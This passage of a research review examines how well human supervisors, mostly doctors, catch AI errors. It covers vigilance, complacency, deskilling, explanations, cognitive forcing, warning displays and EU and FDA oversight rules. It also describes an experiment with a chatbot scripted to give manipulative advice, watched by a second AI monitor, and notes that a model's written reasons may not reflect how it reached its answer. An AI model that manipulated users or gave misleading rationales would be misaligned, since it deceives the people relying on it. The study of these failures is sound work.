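Other experiments found that answering first had little or no effect. Radiologists in Milan followed wrong AI ratings about as often whether they answered before or after seeing them, and answering first did not help participants in the Marburg heart-sound experiment catch errors. Anchoring may matter in some tasks, but it can't explain most of the misses in Milan, where radiologists who had already made a decision still switched to about a third of the wrong ratings.

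People can also anchor on their own first answer. In the trial where access to GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' scores, the researchers suggested that some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test this. If the researchers are right, supervisors who decide before seeing the AI's answer could catch more of its errors but also override more of its correct answers.

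### Fading attention

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that in 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. In his results, published in 1948, the share of double jumps they detected fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

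Like a catch rate, a detection rate alone can't show whether people have become worse at seeing the signal or just less ready to report it, as *Beyond detection rate* argues. Using the false override rate as well separates the two. If *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, then the supervisor's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones is

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

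Suppose a supervisor starts a shift with a catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 20%, which gives a *d′* of about 1.7. Two hours later, the catch rate is 60%. If the false override rate has fallen to 8%, *d′* is still about 1.7, so the supervisor has become more reluctant to intervene but can tell errors from correct decisions as well as before. If the false override rate is still 20%, *d′* has fallen to 1.1, and the supervisor has become worse at telling them apart.

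Mackworth's task resembles monitoring a self-driving car more than approving a dose, because someone monitoring a car may have nothing to do for hours, while someone approving doses must respond to every output. The month-long road studies found that many drivers became more distracted as they got used to partial automation, but the studies measured where drivers looked and what they did with their hands, not whether they missed failures. In Marburg, participants' unaided accuracy held steady over 40 recordings, which is some evidence against rapid fatigue in a short diagnostic session but doesn't show whether accuracy would hold up through a night shift.

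### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People tend to answer "nothing there" sooner when that answer is almost always right.

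Unlike fading attention, this effect depends on how often targets appear, not on how long a person has been watching. The closest test with AI errors is the letter-search experiment described earlier. Its follow-up was inconclusive, so the effect is plausible for AI supervision but not well established.

AI errors can be far rarer in practice than in any of these experiments. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, the AI-supported group had about eight cancers per 1,000 women, of which about 6.4 were found at screening and 1.55 surfaced later. If software failed to mark a tenth of these cancers, a radiologist would see an unmarked one about once in every 1,250 women. In the British eye-tracking experiment, the AI had missed a cancer in 14 of 60 examinations, or almost one in four.

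A more reliable AI also gives its supervisor less practice at recognising errors. If it produces 50 outputs a day and is right 99.9% of the time, the expected number of errors is

50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a day

A supervisor would encounter one error every 20 working days on average. Because errors occur at irregular intervals, about one supervisor in 20 would encounter none in 60 working days. At 95% reliability, the same supervisor would encounter two or three a day.

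Feedback on outcomes could lead supervisors to miss more errors. If the supervisor of the 99.9% reliable system had the catch rate and false override rate from the first worked example, the AI would have been right in more than 98% of the cases where the supervisor intervened. A supervisor who learned this would have good reason to intervene less often, and would then miss more of the AI's few errors.

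### Steady reliability

Experiments on a simple flight simulator suggest that people also monitor a machine less well when its performance never changes. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two such experiments with 40 participants. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of an experiment with the same basic design.

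In the 1992 account, 24 adults steered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the system detected a fault, it turned on a red light and corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault on the gauge and press a key. The researchers told participants that the system was imperfect and needed their supervision, but also asked them to focus on steering and fuel.

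Some participants used a system that caught faults at a constant rate, either 14 out of 16 (87.5%) or nine out of 16 (56.25%). The others used a system that alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating system soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with a constant system did significantly worse from the second block onwards. They improved when the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but still did worse than the alternating group.

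The experiment helps distinguish complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that people assume is working, from the other explanations. Participants could check for faults themselves by looking at the gauge, so the lack of an independent check doesn't explain the result. Rarity alone doesn't explain it either, because people whose constant system left them seven faults per block did no better than those whose system left them two. However, the subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of rarity.

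In the 1993 paper, the difference appeared after about 20 minutes, but only when participants had other work. When they only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied. This suggests that they had missed failures because they were attending to the manual tasks, not because they had lost the ability to sustain attention.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become similarly complacent about AI that rarely makes errors. Their situation is similar in some ways, since a busy doctor has other work and a medical model may perform steadily for months. But the medical experiments described so far did not compare steady with varying reliability at the same average level, so the warning is a reasonable inference from cockpits rather than a finding about doctors. This complacency also differs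 from the mistake of the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle but expected too much of the car.

### Bainbridge's argument and loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why these problems may get worse as machines improve. She wrote about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed.

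Designers install a machine because it controls the plant better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the machine weighs more variables and decides faster than a person can, the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, not verify each decision in real time. Taking over is even harder, because operators lose skill when they no longer do the job by hand, yet they are needed when conditions are abnormal and the work demands more skill than usual. Later operators also lack the experience from before automation that the first operators of an automated plant can rely on. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

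Loss of skill would make supervisors miss errors because they would be less able to check the AI independently. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark suspicious growths. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

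The researchers did not randomise anything, so seasonal variation or a change in the patients could explain the fall. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, also urges caution. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a prompt rather than lost the ability to find adenomas. That habit should fade once they stop using the software, whereas a loss of skill should last longer.

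Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after AI assistance is removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but there was almost no change once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

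Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their other colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian result is also compatible with a lasting fall of about five points among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

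Trainees may even benefit from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality. But the study included only six doctors and used past records rather than assigning the training at random.

These studies measured how many growths doctors found, not how many of the AI's misses they caught while using it, so they offer only indirect evidence that loss of skill weakens supervision. AHRQ raises a related concern about doctors who let software write their notes. People remember information better when they produce it themselves, so these doctors may remember less about the patient and have less to check the next draft against. The prediction is sensible, but AHRQ cites no measurement of it in doctors.

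### Is it automation bias or ordinary deference to advice?

In a trial, Qazi and colleagues found that planted errors in GPT-4o's advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, which they attribute to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so the effect may not be specific to machines.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares wrong AI advice with error-free AI advice. Nobody received advice from a person, so the trial can't show whether physicians miss errors because the advice comes from an AI. Both groups also received AI advice in the team's follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

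Gaube and colleagues' result supports the objection, since wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. However, their estimates don't rule out a modest difference. Human experts also wrote all the advice, so the experiment can't show whether a language model's fluent reasoning is more persuasive than a colleague's. The teacher experiment is evidence against the objection, because teachers let more unfairly harsh marks stand when they believed an AI had done the grading.

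Part of the disagreement is about what "automation bias" means. If it means deferring to a machine more than to a person, Zwaan and colleagues are right that the trial does not demonstrate it. If it means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence, researchers don't need a comparison with a person, but they do need to show that doctors searched less. Recording which other references the doctors consulted, and for how long, would help. The British eye-tracking study comes closer to showing reduced searching, because readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer.

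To test whether the machine makes a difference, researchers could randomly assign doctors to four groups. Two would receive right advice and two wrong advice, with identical wording, and one group of each pair would believe that it came from an experienced colleague. The effect specific to AI would be

(score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right human advice − score with wrong human advice)

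If doctors scored 14 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice under both labels, the difference between the labels would be zero, as Zwaan and colleagues would expect. If they scored 14 points lower under the AI label and 5 points lower under the human one, 9 points would be specific to the AI label. A fifth group with no advice would show how much of each gap arose because wrong advice lowered scores and how much because right advice raised them.

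Such a trial would need many more doctors than the 44 in Qazi and colleagues' trial. If scores varied as much as they did in that trial, it would need about 500 doctors across the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the labels.

When a doctor misses a model's mistake, the harm is the same under either explanation, but the explanation matters for choosing a remedy. Warning doctors about AI may do little if they defer just as readily to a confident colleague.

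## Do explanations, prompts or training help supervisors catch errors?

Explanations have done little to help supervisors catch errors. Warnings about particular outputs look more promising, and making people answer before they see the AI's output has helped in some tasks but not in others. But many of these experiments did not measure how often people rejected correct advice, so they can't show whether an aid improved people's judgement or just made them more suspicious of the AI.

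### What can an explanation show?

Explanations are meant to show doctors why a system recommended something, so that they can spot faulty reasoning and reject the output.

Designers have tried several kinds of explanation. A heatmap colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. A ranking of inputs lists the measurements that mattered most, such as age or blood pressure. Some systems show similar patients from the data the model learned from, and language models can write out their reasons in prose. A counterfactual explanation shows how the scan would have to differ for the output to change. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual explanations did better than two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts,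 and people can understand and trust an explanation even when the answer it explains is wrong.

An explanation may not reflect how the output arose. Many on-screen explanations are only approximations. A language model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that those reasons determined the answer. A model that diagnoses pneumonia mainly because the patient is old could still write a convincing paragraph about a shadow on the lung, and a doctor who checked that paragraph would not learn that the diagnosis was based mainly on age.

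### Do heatmaps expose a biased model?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians notice an AI model's flaw when the explanation does reveal it. In their randomised study, published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. They used each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

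The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. All the clinicians saw the models' predictions, and half also saw heatmaps explaining them. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

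Without any AI, clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right.

| Predictions | Right diagnoses without heatmaps | Right diagnoses with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased models | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Accuracy was about two points higher with heatmaps, whether the model was biased or ordinary. If the heatmaps had exposed the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased models. With those models, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7, and even a 7-point gain would not make up for the 11-point drop that the biased predictions caused.

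Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps showed the model relying on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, and that the team had expected participants to notice. Most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. Clinicians who knew more about such explanations might have done better, since a heatmap is useful only to someone who knows what it represents. The results measure diagnostic accuracy, not the share of AI errors that clinicians caught, because clinicians would have got some of these cases wrong without AI.

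Heatmaps seem to add little to good predictions. The imaging review describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps could be due to chance.

### Do doctors look at explanations when advice is dangerous?

In the sepsis simulation at Imperial College London, the screen showed four explanations next to each recommended dose: similar cases from the training data, the inputs that had mattered most, a comparison of how highly the model rated different treatments, and an estimate of mortality. Nagendran and colleagues used eye tracking to test whether 19 intensive care doctors turned to these explanations when the advice was unsafe.

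The doctors looked at the AI display more when its recommendation was unsafe, fixating on it an average of 962 times per case, compared with 704 when the recommendation was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 per case when the recommendation was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. That increase of a quarter could be due to chance, but the researchers calculated that their sample was too small to detect a difference reliably, so the experiment does not show that doctors ignored the explanations.

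Attention is also an imperfect measure of use, since a doctor may learn something from a quick glance or stare at a chart without understanding it. Every doctor saw all four explanations at once, so the experiment can't show whether any of them affected the catch rate. The experiment does give a reason to distrust surveys, because the doctors' usefulness ratings, which averaged 3.2 out of 4, didn't correlate with how much they looked at the explanations.

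### Do written reasons help?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared formats of written explanation. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice, with its mistakes uncorrected, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a step-by-step argument for a diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

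Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step explanations were right 12 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7 points more often than those who saw only its answer. But when the results are broken down by whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, they don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

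| Format of advice | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 70% | 6–9% |
| List of five diagnoses | 20–37% | 12–25% |

(The ranges cover cases where the accompanying explanation was correct and cases where it was not. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.)

Radiologists caught no larger a share of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasons than when it gave a plain answer. The improvement seems to have come instead from GPT-4 being right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a plain answer, and from radiologists rejecting fewer of its right diagnoses. The reasons may also have helped some radiologists find the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, which these rates don't measure.

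The radiologists also do not seem to have examined the reasoning closely. They accepted correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained a mistake, and 91% of the time when the explanation was sound.

Doctors caught a much smaller share of GPT-4's errors when it listed five diagnoses than when it gave a plain answer, although they routinely use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, which discourages people from thinking of others. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, which may explain part of the gap. Its first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients in the list format and for four or five in the others, and some of those patients may have been harder to diagnose.

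Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step version averaged 189 words and the plain answer 63, so a radiologist reading 240 words a minute would need about half a minute more per case.

Other experiments suggest that written explanations are most dangerous for people who can't check them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly help. Columbia DBMI describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation.

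Some studies can't detect this danger because they include only good advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, all the diagnostic advice was correct, so someone who accepted everything would have had a perfect score.

### Does it help to answer first?

Cognitive forcing began as a way to stop doctors from jumping to a diagnosis, for instance by requiring a checklist, a pause or an explicit reason for ruling out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people rarely examine individual explanations and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent.

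In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion at once rejected it 36% of the time, compared with 52% for those under cognitive forcing. Participants under cognitive forcing also found the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time instead of 8%. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

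Overall accuracy was almost the same with cognitive forcing (57%) as without it (56%), which implies that people did worse with it when the AI was right. The published averages suggest that the false override rate rose from about 28% to 33%, though a change of that size could be due to chance.

We can use the harm condition from the first section to judge whether such a trade is worthwhile. If an aid raises the catch rate by Δ*c* and the false override rate by Δ*f*, it reduces harm when

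*e*·Δ*c*·*H* > (1 − *e*)·Δ*f*·*K*

Cognitive forcing raised the catch rate by 0.16 (Δ*c*) and the false override rate by about 0.05 (Δ*f*). With a quarter of outputs wrong, the benefit of the extra catches nearly equals the harm of the extra false overrides if both kinds of mistake do the same harm, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. If only 5% of outputs were wrong, a missed error would have to be about six times as harmful as a false override for cognitive forcing to be worth using.

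Cognitive forcing also makes a system less acceptable to its users. Participants relied less on wrong advice with the designs that they liked less and found harder. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the average result may be a poor guide to how much cognitive forcing would help a reluctant or tired supervisor.

Later tests in medicine have been less encouraging. Answering first did not help participants in Marburg catch errors about heart sounds. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from a biased AI.

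Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether physicians do better answering before or after an AI. The trial used 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians read the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first. In both groups, the system then compared the two analyses and pointed out disagreements. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, against 82% for those who answered first, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 9 points higher.

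Answering first took an extra 57 seconds per case, on top of about ten and a half minutes. The gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. The scores combine cases with right and wrong advice, so they don't give a catch rate or a false override rate. Since the model scored about 90% alone, seeing its advice early probably helped in most cases. After seeing the AI's analysis, physicians who had answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

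The trial also showed that the AI could anchor on the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation, so hospitals that use cognitive forcing should record the physician's answer without showing it to the model.

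*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports a more favourable result among trainee teachers, who chose a lesson plan and a rationale for it. Those who judged the case before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to copy it when it was misleading. Judging first had much less effect when the recommendation was good, so it probably did more than make the trainees suspicious of AI in general.

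The mixed results may depend on how easily people can check the answer. In the meal experiment, the AI overlooked an ingredient that was visible in the picture, so people who looked for themselves had a fair chance of noticing. In Marburg, participants who answered first lost confidence in their own answers as the AI contradicted them. Cognitive forcing can make people examine the evidence, but it can't help them much if they can't tell from the evidence whether they or the AI is right.

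### Warnings and confidence displays

The simplest aid is a reminder that AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) asked non-experts to classify images of fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. People told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing.

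In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But in a third, participants who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

A general warning takes seconds to read but doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. It can still improve judgement if it prompts people to examine evidence they can check themselves, such as the tissue samples. When they can't check, the warning can only make them more likely to reject the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

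A signal attached to each output can do more if it appears more often when the output is wrong. One option is to show the system's confidence. Buçinca and colleagues did this for meals where the AI's confidence was low, but participants who saw the display did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation. Displays of what a car had detected or planned had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A confidence figure can even mislead, because high confidence in a wrong output gives the supervisor a reason to stop checking.

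In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted by Qazi and colleagues in June 2026, 72 physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the vignettes. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a general reminder, and a coloured traffic light next to each recommendation.

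According to the trial's registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating set the light's color. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. The light therefore both displayed uncertainty and served as an automated second check.

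Physicians who saw the reminder and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores in those cases rose by about 15 points. But some of the gain may have come from physicians who trusted correct advice more because the light was green. The overall score doesn't separate a higher catch rate from a lower false override rate, or the effect of the reminder from that of the light. Both groups had sessions of about 75 minutes, so physicians didn't need extra time to use the signal.

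The traffic light may work less well on mistakes a model makes on its own than on errors researchers plant in otherwise good advice, which other models may easily detect. If a case is so hard that ChatGPT gets it wrong, the three models that check its advice may get it wrong too, and one of them was GPT-5.1 itself. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could then make the physician less likely to catch the error.

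### Can a second AI warn the supervisor?

*AI Watchdog* reports an experiment on this idea outside medicine. The 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to give manipulative advice. For some participants, a second AI monitored the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected manipulation.

Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings and 53.7% with warnings that required no response. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, a form of cognitive forcing, the warnings had no detectable benefit. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

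The experiment can't show whether the warnings improved judgement, because every recommendation participants had to decide on was manipulative. They might have rejected good advice just as readily if it had come with a warning. This matters in practice because the second AI agreed with the script only about 80% of the time during the study.

A second check can also do harm if supervisors relax when it flags nothing. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a supervisor without a checker catches 60% of them, or 30. With a checker, the supervisor catches 90% of the errors it flags but only 30% of the rest. If the checker flags 80% of the errors, the supervisor catches 36 of the 40 flagged errors and three of the other ten, or 39 in total.

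But the Gemini-based checker described earlier flagged only 20% of the clinical notes that contained an omission. At that rate, the supervisor would catch nine of the ten flagged errors and 12 of the other 40, for a total of 21, which is fewer than without the checker. Under these assumptions, a checker has to flag more than half of the errors to raise the catch rate.

### Does it help to see the system fail beforehand?

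General instruction about AI is not enough to protect doctors. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. Another approach is to let people see the system fail before they rely on it. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Nourani and colleagues and by Vered and colleagues in which people who saw an AI fail from the beginning were less inclined to follow its advice. They also warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use the system. If early failures only lower overall trust, they will raise the false override rate as well as the catch rate.

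The Delft and Volvo driving studies suggest that the benefit can also be narrow. But neither included a comparison group of drivers who had not experienced the earlier failure, so they can't show how much that experience helped.

People also have to recognise a failure before they can learn from it, and the doctors studied by Vinas and colleagues mostly did not recognise failures. Training therefore has to show people which outputs were wrong, and preferably why.

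Even people who know how to spot manipulation may still follow a manipulative chatbot's advice. *AI Watchdog* also tested a briefing on manipulative tactics before the conversation. Participants who received it flagged more of the manipulation than others, but the briefing did not significantly reduce how much of the chatbot's advice they followed. Asking them to write their own example of manipulation brought no further improvement.

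Teaching supervisors about the particular mistakes a system makes would probably help more. A doctor who knows that a system tends to miss cancers behind the heart can search there, while one who knows just that it is wrong 5% of the time can only be a little more careful with every output. The mammography experiment by Sossavi and colleagues is consistent with this, but it did not test how much the summary of the AI's common mistakes helped, because all the second readers received it.

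Training takes longer than a prompt, but hospitals don't have to repeat it for every decision. If a doctor reviews 50 outputs a day, waiting 30 seconds before each one takes 25 minutes a day. After 48 working days, the doctor would have spent as much time waiting as a 20-hour course takes.

### Which aids improve judgement, and which only raise suspicion?

Only the explanation-format and meal experiments allow an estimate of both rates. For the other aids, the last column of the table is a judgement based on the information the aid provides.

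| Aid | Catch rate | False override rate | Time | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | No clear gain in accuracy when the AI was biased | No clear gain in accuracy with ordinary predictions | A look at each image | Little of either |
| Step-by-step reasons | Unchanged | Slightly lower | About half a minute per case | More acceptance of right advice |
| Cognitive forcing | 36% to 52% with meals; no benefit with heart sounds | About 28% to 33% with meals | From 30 seconds to a minute and a half per case | Better judgement if people can check the answer |
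| General warnings | Higher | Unknown, probably higher | Seconds | Mostly suspicion |
| Reminder and traffic light | Unknown; combined score up 7.6 points | Unknown | No longer session | Better judgement if the light is accurate |
| Warnings from a second AI | 28% to 46% | Not tested | Seconds | Better judgement if the warnings are accurate |
| Seeing failures beforehand | Probably higher | Possibly higher | Minutes or hours, once | Suspicion, unless people learn which errors to expect |

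More suspicion can still be worthwhile when a missed error does far more harm than a false override, though less so when the system is almost always right.

Aids are most likely to improve supervisors' judgement when they provide new evidence about the case, such as a second, independent assessment. A heatmap or written explanation mostly provides more information about the AI's answer, and the supervisor still has to work out whether that answer is right.

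## What follows for rules and systems that rely on a human supervisor?

A rule that requires a human supervisor prevents harm only if that person catches enough of the system's errors. Catch rates in the experiments ranged from about 16% to over 80%, so rule-makers can't assume the rate will be good. The main European and American rules nevertheless set no minimum catch rate. They describe what the supervisor should be able to do, or make that person responsible for the result.

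### What do current rules ask of the supervisor?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software that prioritises emergency calls. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is mainly about design. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and enable supervisors to do the five things listed in the table below.

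These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as emergency-call software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So a private clinic could still be using an exempt system in 2031. The Act does not cover purely military systems, and cars fall mainly under separate vehicle rules.

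The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for clinicians does not count as a device. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, non-device software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. Software for urgent decisions can't either, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review and automation bias increases under time pressure. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart problems may escape device regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours will not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026),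 a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The FDA is right to consider time, but time alone doesn't ensure that a reviewer will notice an error. Software that helps clinicians assemble discharge papers can qualify for the exemption. In the paediatric trial described earlier, doctors reviewing such papers left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations uncorrected.

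The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. Ashoo quotes its April 2024 policy: "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Under the policy, doctors must justify their decisions even when they can't explain how the AI reached its recommendation.

| Demand | Ability it presupposes | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU: understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Noticing that a system has started to fail | Few participants in Marburg mentioned the decline unprompted |
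| EU: remain aware of automation bias | Turning awareness into better decisions | Planted errors misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course |
| EU: interpret the output correctly | Finding faults with the help of explanations | Heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models |
| EU: disregard or override the output | Telling wrong outputs from right ones | Results varied widely with the type of error |
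| EU: stop the system | Recognising danger in time | 28% of drivers on Volvo's test track hit the obstacle |
| FDA exemption: review the basis for a recommendation | Having the time and knowledge to check it | Doctors missed plausible errors even when they had time |
| Medical boards: answer for any harm | Working out the right answer without the AI | Doctors often could not do this with difficult scans |

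Developers also control only some of the conditions that affect supervisors. A developer can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but the hospital decides how many cases a doctor must review at the end of a shift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on developers therefore does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce.

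The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty on employers. They previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now need only take measures to support that knowledge. This may make little difference to how many errors staff catch, since general instruction did not fully protect physicians from planted errors.

### Do oversight rules legitimise faulty systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Its author, Ben Green, argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, yet policymakers treat it as a remedy for an algorithm's flaws. An agency can therefore adopt an algorithm that it might otherwise have had to reject, and when the algorithm causes harm, the blame can fall on the employee who failed to correct it. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have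 to justify the algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

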